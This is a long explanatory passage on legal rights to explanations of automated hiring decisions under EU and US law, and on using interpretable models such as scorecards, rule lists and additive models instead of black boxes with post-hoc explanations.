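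*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her, by automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that the actual assessment had been the opposite. If so, the explanation failed even on fidelity, because it gave a different result from the model's for the one person it was meant to cover.

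The judges held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and show them which of their personal data the system used. The controller must provide it even if the model is complicated. The right exists mainly so that people can give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

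The Austrian court's expert had wanted CK to receive much more:

- the personal data that the agency had processed;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the formula assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

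The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list. It said that handing over a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like CK's, it suggested that a national court could accept an account of how far changes in her data would have led to a different result. Such an account is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term.

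Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. Under the ruling, a controller that claims this must give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. So an employer can't refuse to explain a rejection just because its vendor keeps the model secret.

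The Austrian court worried that the right would be useless if controllers could give false explanations undetected. The ruling only partly solves this problem. An explanation must describe what the system actually did, but an applicant who receives a plausible false one may have no reason to complain, and a model's owner can shape what an explanation reveals. If someone does complain, an authority with access to the model could rerun the applicant's data through it.

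### Would the usual explanations be enough?

The example applicant passed the work test but was rejected for having a gap and less than five years' experience. Suppose the decision was fully automated and the applicant asks for an explanation. The table compares some possible replies with the ruling. The assessments are interpretations, since the judges didn't consider these methods.

| Reply | Assessment |
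|---|---|
| The scoring formula | Accurate, and perhaps short enough to be acceptable with a few words of explanation |
| A surrogate rule: "We interview people with five years' experience" | Inadequate, because it omits the test and the gap, both of which the model used |
| A SHAP chart: test +15, experience −17.5, gap −7.5 | Names the right data but doesn't show what would have changed the decision |
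| "You would have got an interview with five years' experience" | True, but conceals the gap |
| "You would have got an interview with five years' experience or without the gap" | Close to what the judges suggested, but doesn't say that the system also used the test result |

The last reply would probably be enough if the employer added that the system had also counted the test result in the applicant's favour. It identifies all three inputs in two sentences.

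Surrogates are the riskiest choice because the words "actually applied" describe faithfulness rather than fidelity. An employer that sent applicants the parental-leave rule from the first section would be telling them it had used data it hadn't. A surrogate could still meet the standard if someone with access to the model had confirmed that both use the same inputs in the same way.

A SHAP chart could mislead applicants in the same way if it preserves correlations between inputs. Breaking those correlations would avoid this problem, but the employer would also have to state the chart's baseline.

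A language model's written reasons are easy to read but may not describe what affected the decision. The employer could instead test edited versions of the résumé and report which changes altered the decision.

### What courts and lawmakers require for platform workers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered a similar question about work in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

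The court expected the companies to tell drivers which factors the systems had used and how much weight each had. Drivers needed enough detail to understand the reasons for a decision, but not the complete algorithm. SHAP and LIME can both give a figure for the example applicant's gap that differs from the 20 points the formula deducts, even though a requirement to state weights seems to favour feature attributions like these. An employer with access to the formula should give the actual deduction and say when it applies. In a model made of hundreds of trees, however, a factor may have no single weight, so the employer would have to describe its effect on the particular person.

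The EU's Platform Work Directive makes such duties more specific for people who find work through digital platforms, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their automated decision systems and the relative importance of each. Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform can't avoid the duty by having a manager make the final choice. A platform must give written reasons if it restricts, suspends or terminates someone's account or refuses to pay them. The worker can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

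A chart showing the average importance of each input might help a platform comply with Article 9, but it wouldn't show why the platform suspended a particular driver. To explain the suspension, the platform needs to state the facts and reasons in that driver's case. The statement could include a counterfactual such as "you would have kept your account with two fewer cancellations". But if the real ground was suspected fraud, the driver also needs to know which trips looked suspicious.

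Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the Directive into national law. A directive doesn't normally bind a private company until a country has done this. Progress has been slow, as Szabová (2026) reported in August in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. Key provisions of the Czech draft law would take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. In May, the German government was still drafting its law and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). A driver's rights under the Directive in December 2026 will therefore depend on the country, and a rejected applicant for an ordinary job will usually have to rely on the GDPR.

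### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation, which doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. The official text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that a *deployer*, such as an employer using a screening tool, makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it would mostly help people outside the GDPR right because a human made the decision.

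No explanation of a model's output can cover everything that Article 86 requires. Suppose a recruiter sees the example applicant's score of 40, ignores the cut-off, and interviews only the two applicants who scored 80. The counterfactual "without the gap, your score would have been 60" is true of the model, but a score of 60 would still not have got the applicant an interview. The employer has to explain that the recruiter used the scores as a ranking and chose the top two, which it can do only if it keeps records of how recruiters use the tool.

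A surrogate or a SHAP chart could describe the score, but the employer would still have to explain what the recruiter did with it. According to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex (2024), the explanation should also give people a basis for exercising their rights. The example applicant should therefore learn about the gap, since it could be an error in the record or the basis of a discrimination claim.

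It is less clear when applicants will be able to use this right. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most duties for them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not change Article 86, but that article depends on the high-risk classification.

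An applicant could argue that the right already applies, since Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and lawmakers did not postpone it. But under Article 111, which was also amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Every screening tool in use in December 2026 will have been on the market before then. So an applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 yet, although no court seems to have decided the question.

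The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. The European Union specifies that once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling the same type and model on the old terms as long as the design stays the same. An employer that buys an unchanged tool in 2029 might therefore still owe no explanation under Article 86, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Retraining a model on new data can change both its decisions and the correct explanations of them, but it is uncertain whether retraining would count as a significant design change.

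The research programme AlgoSoc published a commentary predicting that Article 86 would have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC says explanations under Article 86 should let people challenge decisions effectively. The postponement makes the GDPR even more important for applicants in the meantime.

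### Disputes and notices in the United States

US federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to an explanation, although it requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Applicants have therefore tried to use older laws that were not written for AI.

In January 2026, applicants sued the recruitment software company Eightfold in California. They claim that its applicant scores are *consumer reports* under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that covers background checks. Eightfold denies the claims. It says it uses data provided by candidates or its customers and doesn't collect information from social media.

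If the applicants are right, employers would need a person's permission before obtaining such a score. Before rejecting the person because of it, they would have to give the person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. The person could then dispute inaccurate or incomplete information, and the company that supplied the report would have to investigate.

This is mainly a right to correct information. If the example applicant's report showed a gap that never happened, the applicant could have it removed, and the score would rise to 60. If the gap was real, there would be nothing to correct, and the Act wouldn't require the employer to explain that the gap had lowered the score by 20 points. A surrogate, an attribution or a counterfactual would not replace the copy of the report, because the applicant needs to see the recorded facts to find an error.

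In the discrimination case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The applicants argue, among other things, that employment gaps can act as proxies for protected traits. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 she allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither found that Workday discriminated. Workday denies the allegations and says that its customers control their own hiring decisions.

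Even a faithful post-hoc explanation couldn't settle a claim about employment gaps. It might confirm that a model deducts points for them, but it wouldn't show which applicants have them. The effect of the example model's deduction on women or disabled people depends on how many of them would have passed without it, so the parties would have to compare outcomes for real applicants.

Some states have begun to require notices about AI. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants and employees when they use it in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The notice doesn't have to explain a particular result.

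California's privacy regulations come closer to the GDPR. They cover automated tools that replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, including hiring, promotion and dismissal. On request, a business must explain in plain language why it used the tool, how the tool processed the person's information to produce its output, and what the outcome was. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

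The California rule is about how the tool produced an output for one person, so a global surrogate would be a poor way to comply. An attribution might help if the business also disclosed the baseline and explained the numbers in words. A counterfactual would show what mattered to the result, but may not describe how the tool processed the rest of the person's information. The regulations let businesses withhold trade secrets. They don't apply if a person with the authority to change the decision properly reviews the output along with other relevant information.

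### Explaining a decision and justifying the method

An employer that explains a rejection perfectly may still have used an unlawful selection method. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, applicants can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Once they prove this effect, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For age claims like those against Workday, the employer must instead show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on such effects, but applicants can still sue under Title VII.

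To see why explaining the model can't show that it is job-related, suppose that two employers use the example model for different jobs. As an experiment, each also hires some people the model would have rejected and rates everyone's performance after a year. The average ratings, out of five, for people who passed the test but have less than five years' experience are:

| | Employer A | Employer B |
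|---|---|---|
| No employment gap | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Employment gap | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Both employers would give the example applicant the same explanation, and it would be equally faithful for both, because they use the same formula. But only employer A has evidence that people with gaps do the job worse; employer B's own data don't support the deduction.

Evidence of validity, which Campion reviews, can support such a deduction. The average correlation he found between machine learning scores and job performance makes it plausible that such tools can meet professional and legal standards for selection. But an average across studies doesn't validate a particular vendor's model for a particular job. An employer needs evidence about the job it is filling, or a good argument that results from elsewhere apply to it.

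Employers usually lack the data in the table because they don't hire the people their model rejects. A strong correlation among the people they did hire would be weak evidence that the deduction is justified. Statistical corrections can partly account for the missing low scorers, but they require assumptions about people nobody observed at work.

A model whose scores predict performance well might be job-related even if nobody can explain how it calculates them. The employer could then defend the method under Title VII but fail to give a European applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires.

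Explanations can still help the parties decide what the employer needs to justify. Title VII generally requires applicants to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, although they can challenge the whole process if its elements can't be separated for analysis. A faithful explanation that isolates the gap deduction would let them challenge it directly. They could also win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less discriminatory effect. For the example model, they could propose removing the deduction and compare how well the two versions predict performance.

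## Using an interpretable model instead

An employer could avoid many of these problems by choosing an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow its actual calculation. The explanation is then the model itself, or the part of it that applied to the applicant. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions about people should rely on such models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Her applications are in criminal justice, health care, energy and credit, so showing how well the argument applies to personnel decisions requires separate evidence.

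### Rudin's argument, step by step

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. No explanation of a black box can have perfect fidelity. If one did, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box any more.
2. Any simpler explanation is therefore wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people can't trust the explanations or the model.
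3. When the data have meaningful fields, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones, so there is usually little to lose by using one.

The first step equates matching a model's outputs with copying its calculation. Take a scorecard that gives two points for five years' experience, one for passing the work test and one for having no employment gap, where anyone with at least two points gets an interview. It produces the same decision as the example model for all eight possible applicants, but it calculates differently because it has no interaction. For real models, Vidal and Ferry describe a method that shrinks a large collection of decision trees without changing its decision for any possible input. The program searches for an input on which the small and large versions disagree, corrects the small version, and repeats until it finds none.

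This barely weakens Rudin's conclusion, because an employer with such a scorecard could use it instead of the original model. But the first step doesn't work against explanations of a single decision. "No experience and a gap" is exactly right for the example applicant but can't replace the model, because it doesn't cover most other applicants.

As for the second step, an employer can run the surrogate and the model on every applicant and see which tenth they disagree about. This check can't find explanations that give the right decision for the wrong reason. For instance, "Interview if experienced" correctly rejects the example applicant but leaves out the gap. Rudin also makes this point, and prefers to call such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide in both directions, since the employer can identify the disagreements but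 some of the agreements are misleading.

She also makes a practical argument that doesn't depend on fidelity: models with fewer inputs are less exposed to data-entry errors. COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, uses more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error. With three inputs, the figure is 3%, and an applicant could check all three in a minute.

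### What the alternatives look like

Criminologists were already writing scorecards by hand in the 1920s, but modern software chooses the items and points from data. One program that Rudin helped to develop, RiskSLIM, allows only whole numbers of points from −10 to 10 and penalizes a scorecard for each item it includes. One scorecard it produced for predicting reoffending has five items, each worth plus or minus one point, and a total of 1 means a 50% risk. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is easier but tends to give less accurate scorecards.

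A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. The software looks for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of people misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If the penalty per rule, λ, is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct the prediction for at least 1% of people. On data from Florida, a program called CORELS took less than a minute to find the best possible list, which had three rules about age, sex and past offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. One rule predicted an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, so anyone can see, without special software, that it uses sex.

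The penalty for length can hurt people with unusual records. Suppose an employer trains a rule list on past decisions that followed the example formula. The rule "Interview if experienced" is wrong only about applicants who passed the test, lack the experience and have no gap. If they make up 0.5% of applicants and λ is 0.01, the software stops at that one rule and the employer rejects all of them. Their explanation would be perfectly faithful, but the original model would have selected them for an interview.

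An *additive model* draws one curve for each input and adds up the values. This allows for effects that level off, which a scorecard can capture only in steps. *InterpretML* (2019) describes a version called the Explainable Boosting Machine, which uses gradient boosting but trains on one input at a time, in rotation and in very small steps. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\text{Score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

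(For a yes-or-no outcome, a further function turns the total into a probability.)

Without the pair terms, the best additive version of the example model is the familiar weighted sum that gives the example applicant 45 points instead of 40. Adding one term for experience and gap together makes it match the example model exactly. But if the software centres every term on its average, the applicant's chart starts at 50 and shows +15 for the test, −15 for experience, −5 for the gap and −5 for the combination. No bar shows the 20 points the applicant lost because of the gap. A reader with the full set of curves can work out this loss, because removing the gap moves each of the last two bars from −5 to +5. SHAP splits the combination's −5 equally between experience and the gap, so the reader can't work out the 20-point loss from the applicant's chart.

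A *hybrid* uses rules for the easy cases and a black box for the rest. For the example model, the rules could be to interview everyone with the experience and reject everyone with neither the experience nor a passed test. Those rules decide six of the eight profiles. The other two, including the example applicant's, go to the black box. The general weakness of hybrids in hiring is that the applicants whose cases are hardest to decide still don't get a readable reason.

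| Model | What the example applicant could read | Same decision as the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 1 point for the test, and an interview needs 2 | 8 of 8 |
| Rule list | No experience and a gap, so rejected | 8 of 8 |
| Additive, no pair term | 45 points: +15 test, −15 experience, −5 gap | 7 of 8 |
| Additive, with pair term | 40 points: as above, and −5 for the combination | 8 of 8 |
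| Hybrid | Nothing, unless someone explains the black box | 8 of 8 |

The scorecard matches the example model perfectly only on decisions at the cut-off. An experienced applicant who passed the test gets four points without a gap and three with one, whereas the example model gives both 80. If the employer ranked people by their points, the scorecard would penalize these applicants for a gap, which the example model does not do.

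### How much accuracy an employer gives up

Rudin's third step is an empirical claim, and she offers a theory, not a proof, of why it should hold. An employer often has many similarly accurate models to choose from (the Rashomon effect), and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. She reports that interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes in a 2018 contest to explain black-box credit models. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and then correcting the data improved it significantly. Comparing models on a fixed data set does not measure the gain from correcting the data.

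The opposite view is still common. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, says that simple models often have modest or relatively low accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. Results on standard data sets partly support both sides. In the rebuilding test by Selbæk and Hammer, additive curves scored 0.900 and the black boxes 0.917. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven data sets by F-score averaged over the classes. The better of a logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.015 to 0.042 of XGBoost on five of them, but was behind by 0.098 on another and 0.190 on the last. How much accuracy a simple model loses therefore depends heavily on the task, and an employer can't look it up in advance.

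Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model the employer tries. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting numbers, but no method was reliably best at yes-or-no predictions, and the properties of the data didn't help much in predicting which would do best. In a paper on employee turnover, Artelt and Gregoriades say that black boxes tend to be more accurate than interpretable methods such as decision trees, but a black box that beats a decision tree may not beat every other interpretable model. Training took much longer in Billa and colleagues' tests when the methods searched for the smallest possible model.

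The evidence from personnel selection mostly favours simple models, at least for standard test scores. In *A simulation of the impacts of machine learning*, Landers, Auer and colleagues (2023) simulated 1.2 billion participants in selection-test studies, under 31,752 combinations of design choices. For predicting job performance from overall scores on several tests, machine learning beat ordinary regression on average only when there were fewer than about three people per test. An employer with ten tests and 300 past hires has 30 people per test. Machine learning was more consistently useful for identifying tests the employer could drop, which makes the model simpler.

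The result changed when the models received answers to individual questions instead of overall scores. Several machine learning methods were then consistently more accurate than regression, especially random forests and the elastic net. But the elastic net is a weighted sum, with a penalty that shrinks the weights and removes some, so part of the gain doesn't require a black box. The simulated data also contained only the patterns the researchers programmed. If those were mostly straight-line relationships, there were few patterns that only a complex model could capture.

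Results from other data support the same conclusion, though. *Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression*, a dissertation, found that the two methods had equivalent validity in predicting misconduct among military cadets in two studies and job performance ratings in a third. According to Temple University's summary of *Revisiting the nature and strength of the personality job performance relations*, In-Sue Oh and colleagues report that nonlinear models were slightly better than linear ones at predicting performance from personality. Conscientiousness was the strongest predictor, but extremely high levels brought no further improvement. A weighted sum can't represent that, but an additive model would show it as a curve that flattens out.

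There is less evidence on turnover. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) describes a neural network that accounts for competing employers and for how departures spread among colleagues. Its inventors expect managers to hesitate to use a model they can't interpret, and they explain it with a form of SHAP. An additive model could include some of the same information as inputs, such as the share of a person's colleagues who left in the past year. Only a direct comparison could show how much accuracy would be lost.

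Rudin proposes that governments forbid black-box models for certain important decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal is to require organisations that introduce a black-box model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem. Even without such a law, an employer can ask a vendor for that figure before buying, and it would be more useful than most of the explanations the vendor could supply.

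A readable model isn't necessarily helpful, however. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises one study of 16 drug-research tasks, in which interpretable models lost only a limited amount of accuracy, and another in real policy settings, which found no direct trade-off with accuracy but also found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable. Equally accurate simple models can still disagree about individuals. As Vidal and Ferry point out, this lets an organisation choose the one with better properties in other respects. For example, the employer could look for a scorecard that predicts equally well without using gaps.

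### Résumés, interviews and many jobs at once

Landers and colleagues expect machine learning to be most valuable in selection when the data are text, images, audio, video or traces of behaviour. Scorecards can't use such data directly. A résumé, for example, has no field for "good writing", and giving every word its own weight would make the model unreadable.

Scorecards are also harder to build for matching people to many different jobs, because most kinds of job would have too few past hires. A retailer can build one for its warehouse staff, but a job site may have thousands of kinds of vacancy. It could instead score the fit between a person and a job, using inputs such as the share of required skills the person has and the distance to work. The staffing agency Gojob already describes each match with 14 features, so an additive model would be worth trying there. But calculating the share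 of required skills involves deciding whether "stock control" counts as "inventory management", and current systems use neural networks for that sort of judgment.

Some researchers build readable steps into the neural network itself. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of earlier photographs, such as a typical head or throat, and adding up the similarities. These comparisons are the network's actual calculation, and the networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. A similar network could compare passages in a résumé with passages from earlier ones. The recruiter would see which passages it had matched, but would still find it hard to follow what the network had learned to count as similar.

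### Letting a language model fill in the scorecard

A language model could also read the résumé and rate it on a few attributes, and a scorecard could then use those ratings. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig et al., 2023) reports that organisations commonly use machine learning to score narrative text in selection. In the New York project, where the data included free-text repair tickets, the most accurate models Rudin's team found were simple ones with carefully constructed features.

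Whether this restores interpretability depends on what the language model has to rate. If it fills in "years of relevant experience: 4", the applicant can compare that with the résumé. Suppose the example applicant has five years' experience but the language model misread a date. The correct score is 80, not 40, and one line in a letter would expose the mistake. The employer could also remove names before the model reads the résumé, and measure its errors on each input separately.

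If the language model instead rates "leadership potential: 2 out of 5", the scorecard shows exactly how many points the candidate lost because of the rating, but not why the model gave it. The candidate's name, college or page layout could have influenced it. The score then still depends on a black box, and the model's written reason for the 2 has all the weaknesses of the reasons that language models give for whole decisions. A reasonable test for each input is whether two recruiters reading the same résumé would usually agree on its value. They would probably agree on years of experience and possession of a licence but not on leadership potential.

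Even factual inputs need checking, because a language model can fail to notice that a qualification is missing from a résumé, as happened in the audit by Roy and colleagues. But the employer can count these errors, which is harder when the same model reads the résumé and makes the decision in one step.

### Keeping an interpretable model secret

Vendors may object that nobody would pay for a scorecard that fits on a postcard. Rudin considers this the one major obstacle that only policy can overcome. She notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Employers may also worry that applicants would game a published model. She replies that if a model measures quality accurately, applicants would have to improve to game it. This is true of a good skills test but not of an input such as an employment gap.

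Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, offer a partial answer to the objection about secrecy. The company keeps its model private but gives each rejected person a rule that is true of it. Their method, Faithful Defense, works on models that consist of rules for rejection:

1. Find a rule in the model that the person meets.
2. Add a few more facts about the person, chosen so that the longer rule fits as few other people as possible.
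3. If an earlier explanation already fits the next person, use it again, so as to reveal nothing new.

Everyone who matches the released rule would also be rejected, so the rule has no exceptions. The authors tested this on three sets of credit data, where simulated attackers sent up to 2,000 made-up applications and tried to copy the model from the replies. They compared it with LIME, whose explanations they converted into rules of the same form. The false positive rate is the share of people the model approved who nevertheless matched a rule for refusal:

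| Data set | Faithful Defense | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 0% | 19.78% |
| German credit | 0% | 15.71% |
| Loan approval | 0% | 3.33% |

These rates show that a company can keep its model secret without using approximate explanations. It doesn't follow that a fifth of LIME's explanations were false, because LIME isn't designed to produce rules without exceptions and the rates seem to come from pooling many explanations.

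The added facts can mislead, though. Suppose a vendor keeps the example model secret and its software extends the applicant's rule to "no experience, a gap and a passed test". The model rejects every such person, so the statement is true, but it sounds as if passing the test counted against the applicant. Zhong and colleagues defend such additions on the grounds that the company could split the original rule into two, one for people who passed and one for people who failed, without changing any decision. By that reasoning, whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the company writes its model down. If the data included sex, the software could even add "and is a woman" to a rule that applies equally to men. An employer would do better to send the original rule, or at least to say which facts the decision depended on.

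The method also reports only one reason when there are several. An applicant with no experience, a failed test and a gap might be told only about the experience and the test. If they then pass the test, they could be rejected again because of the gap. Zhong and colleagues therefore want the explanation to include a warning that other reasons may exist.

The method also cannot keep a model secret forever, because an attacker with enough queries can copy a model from its decisions alone. On two of the three data sets, copying was clearly slower with the method than when the original rules were sent. A competitor would find copying harder in hiring, where each query is a job application, than with a scoring interface that answers thousands of queries in an afternoon.
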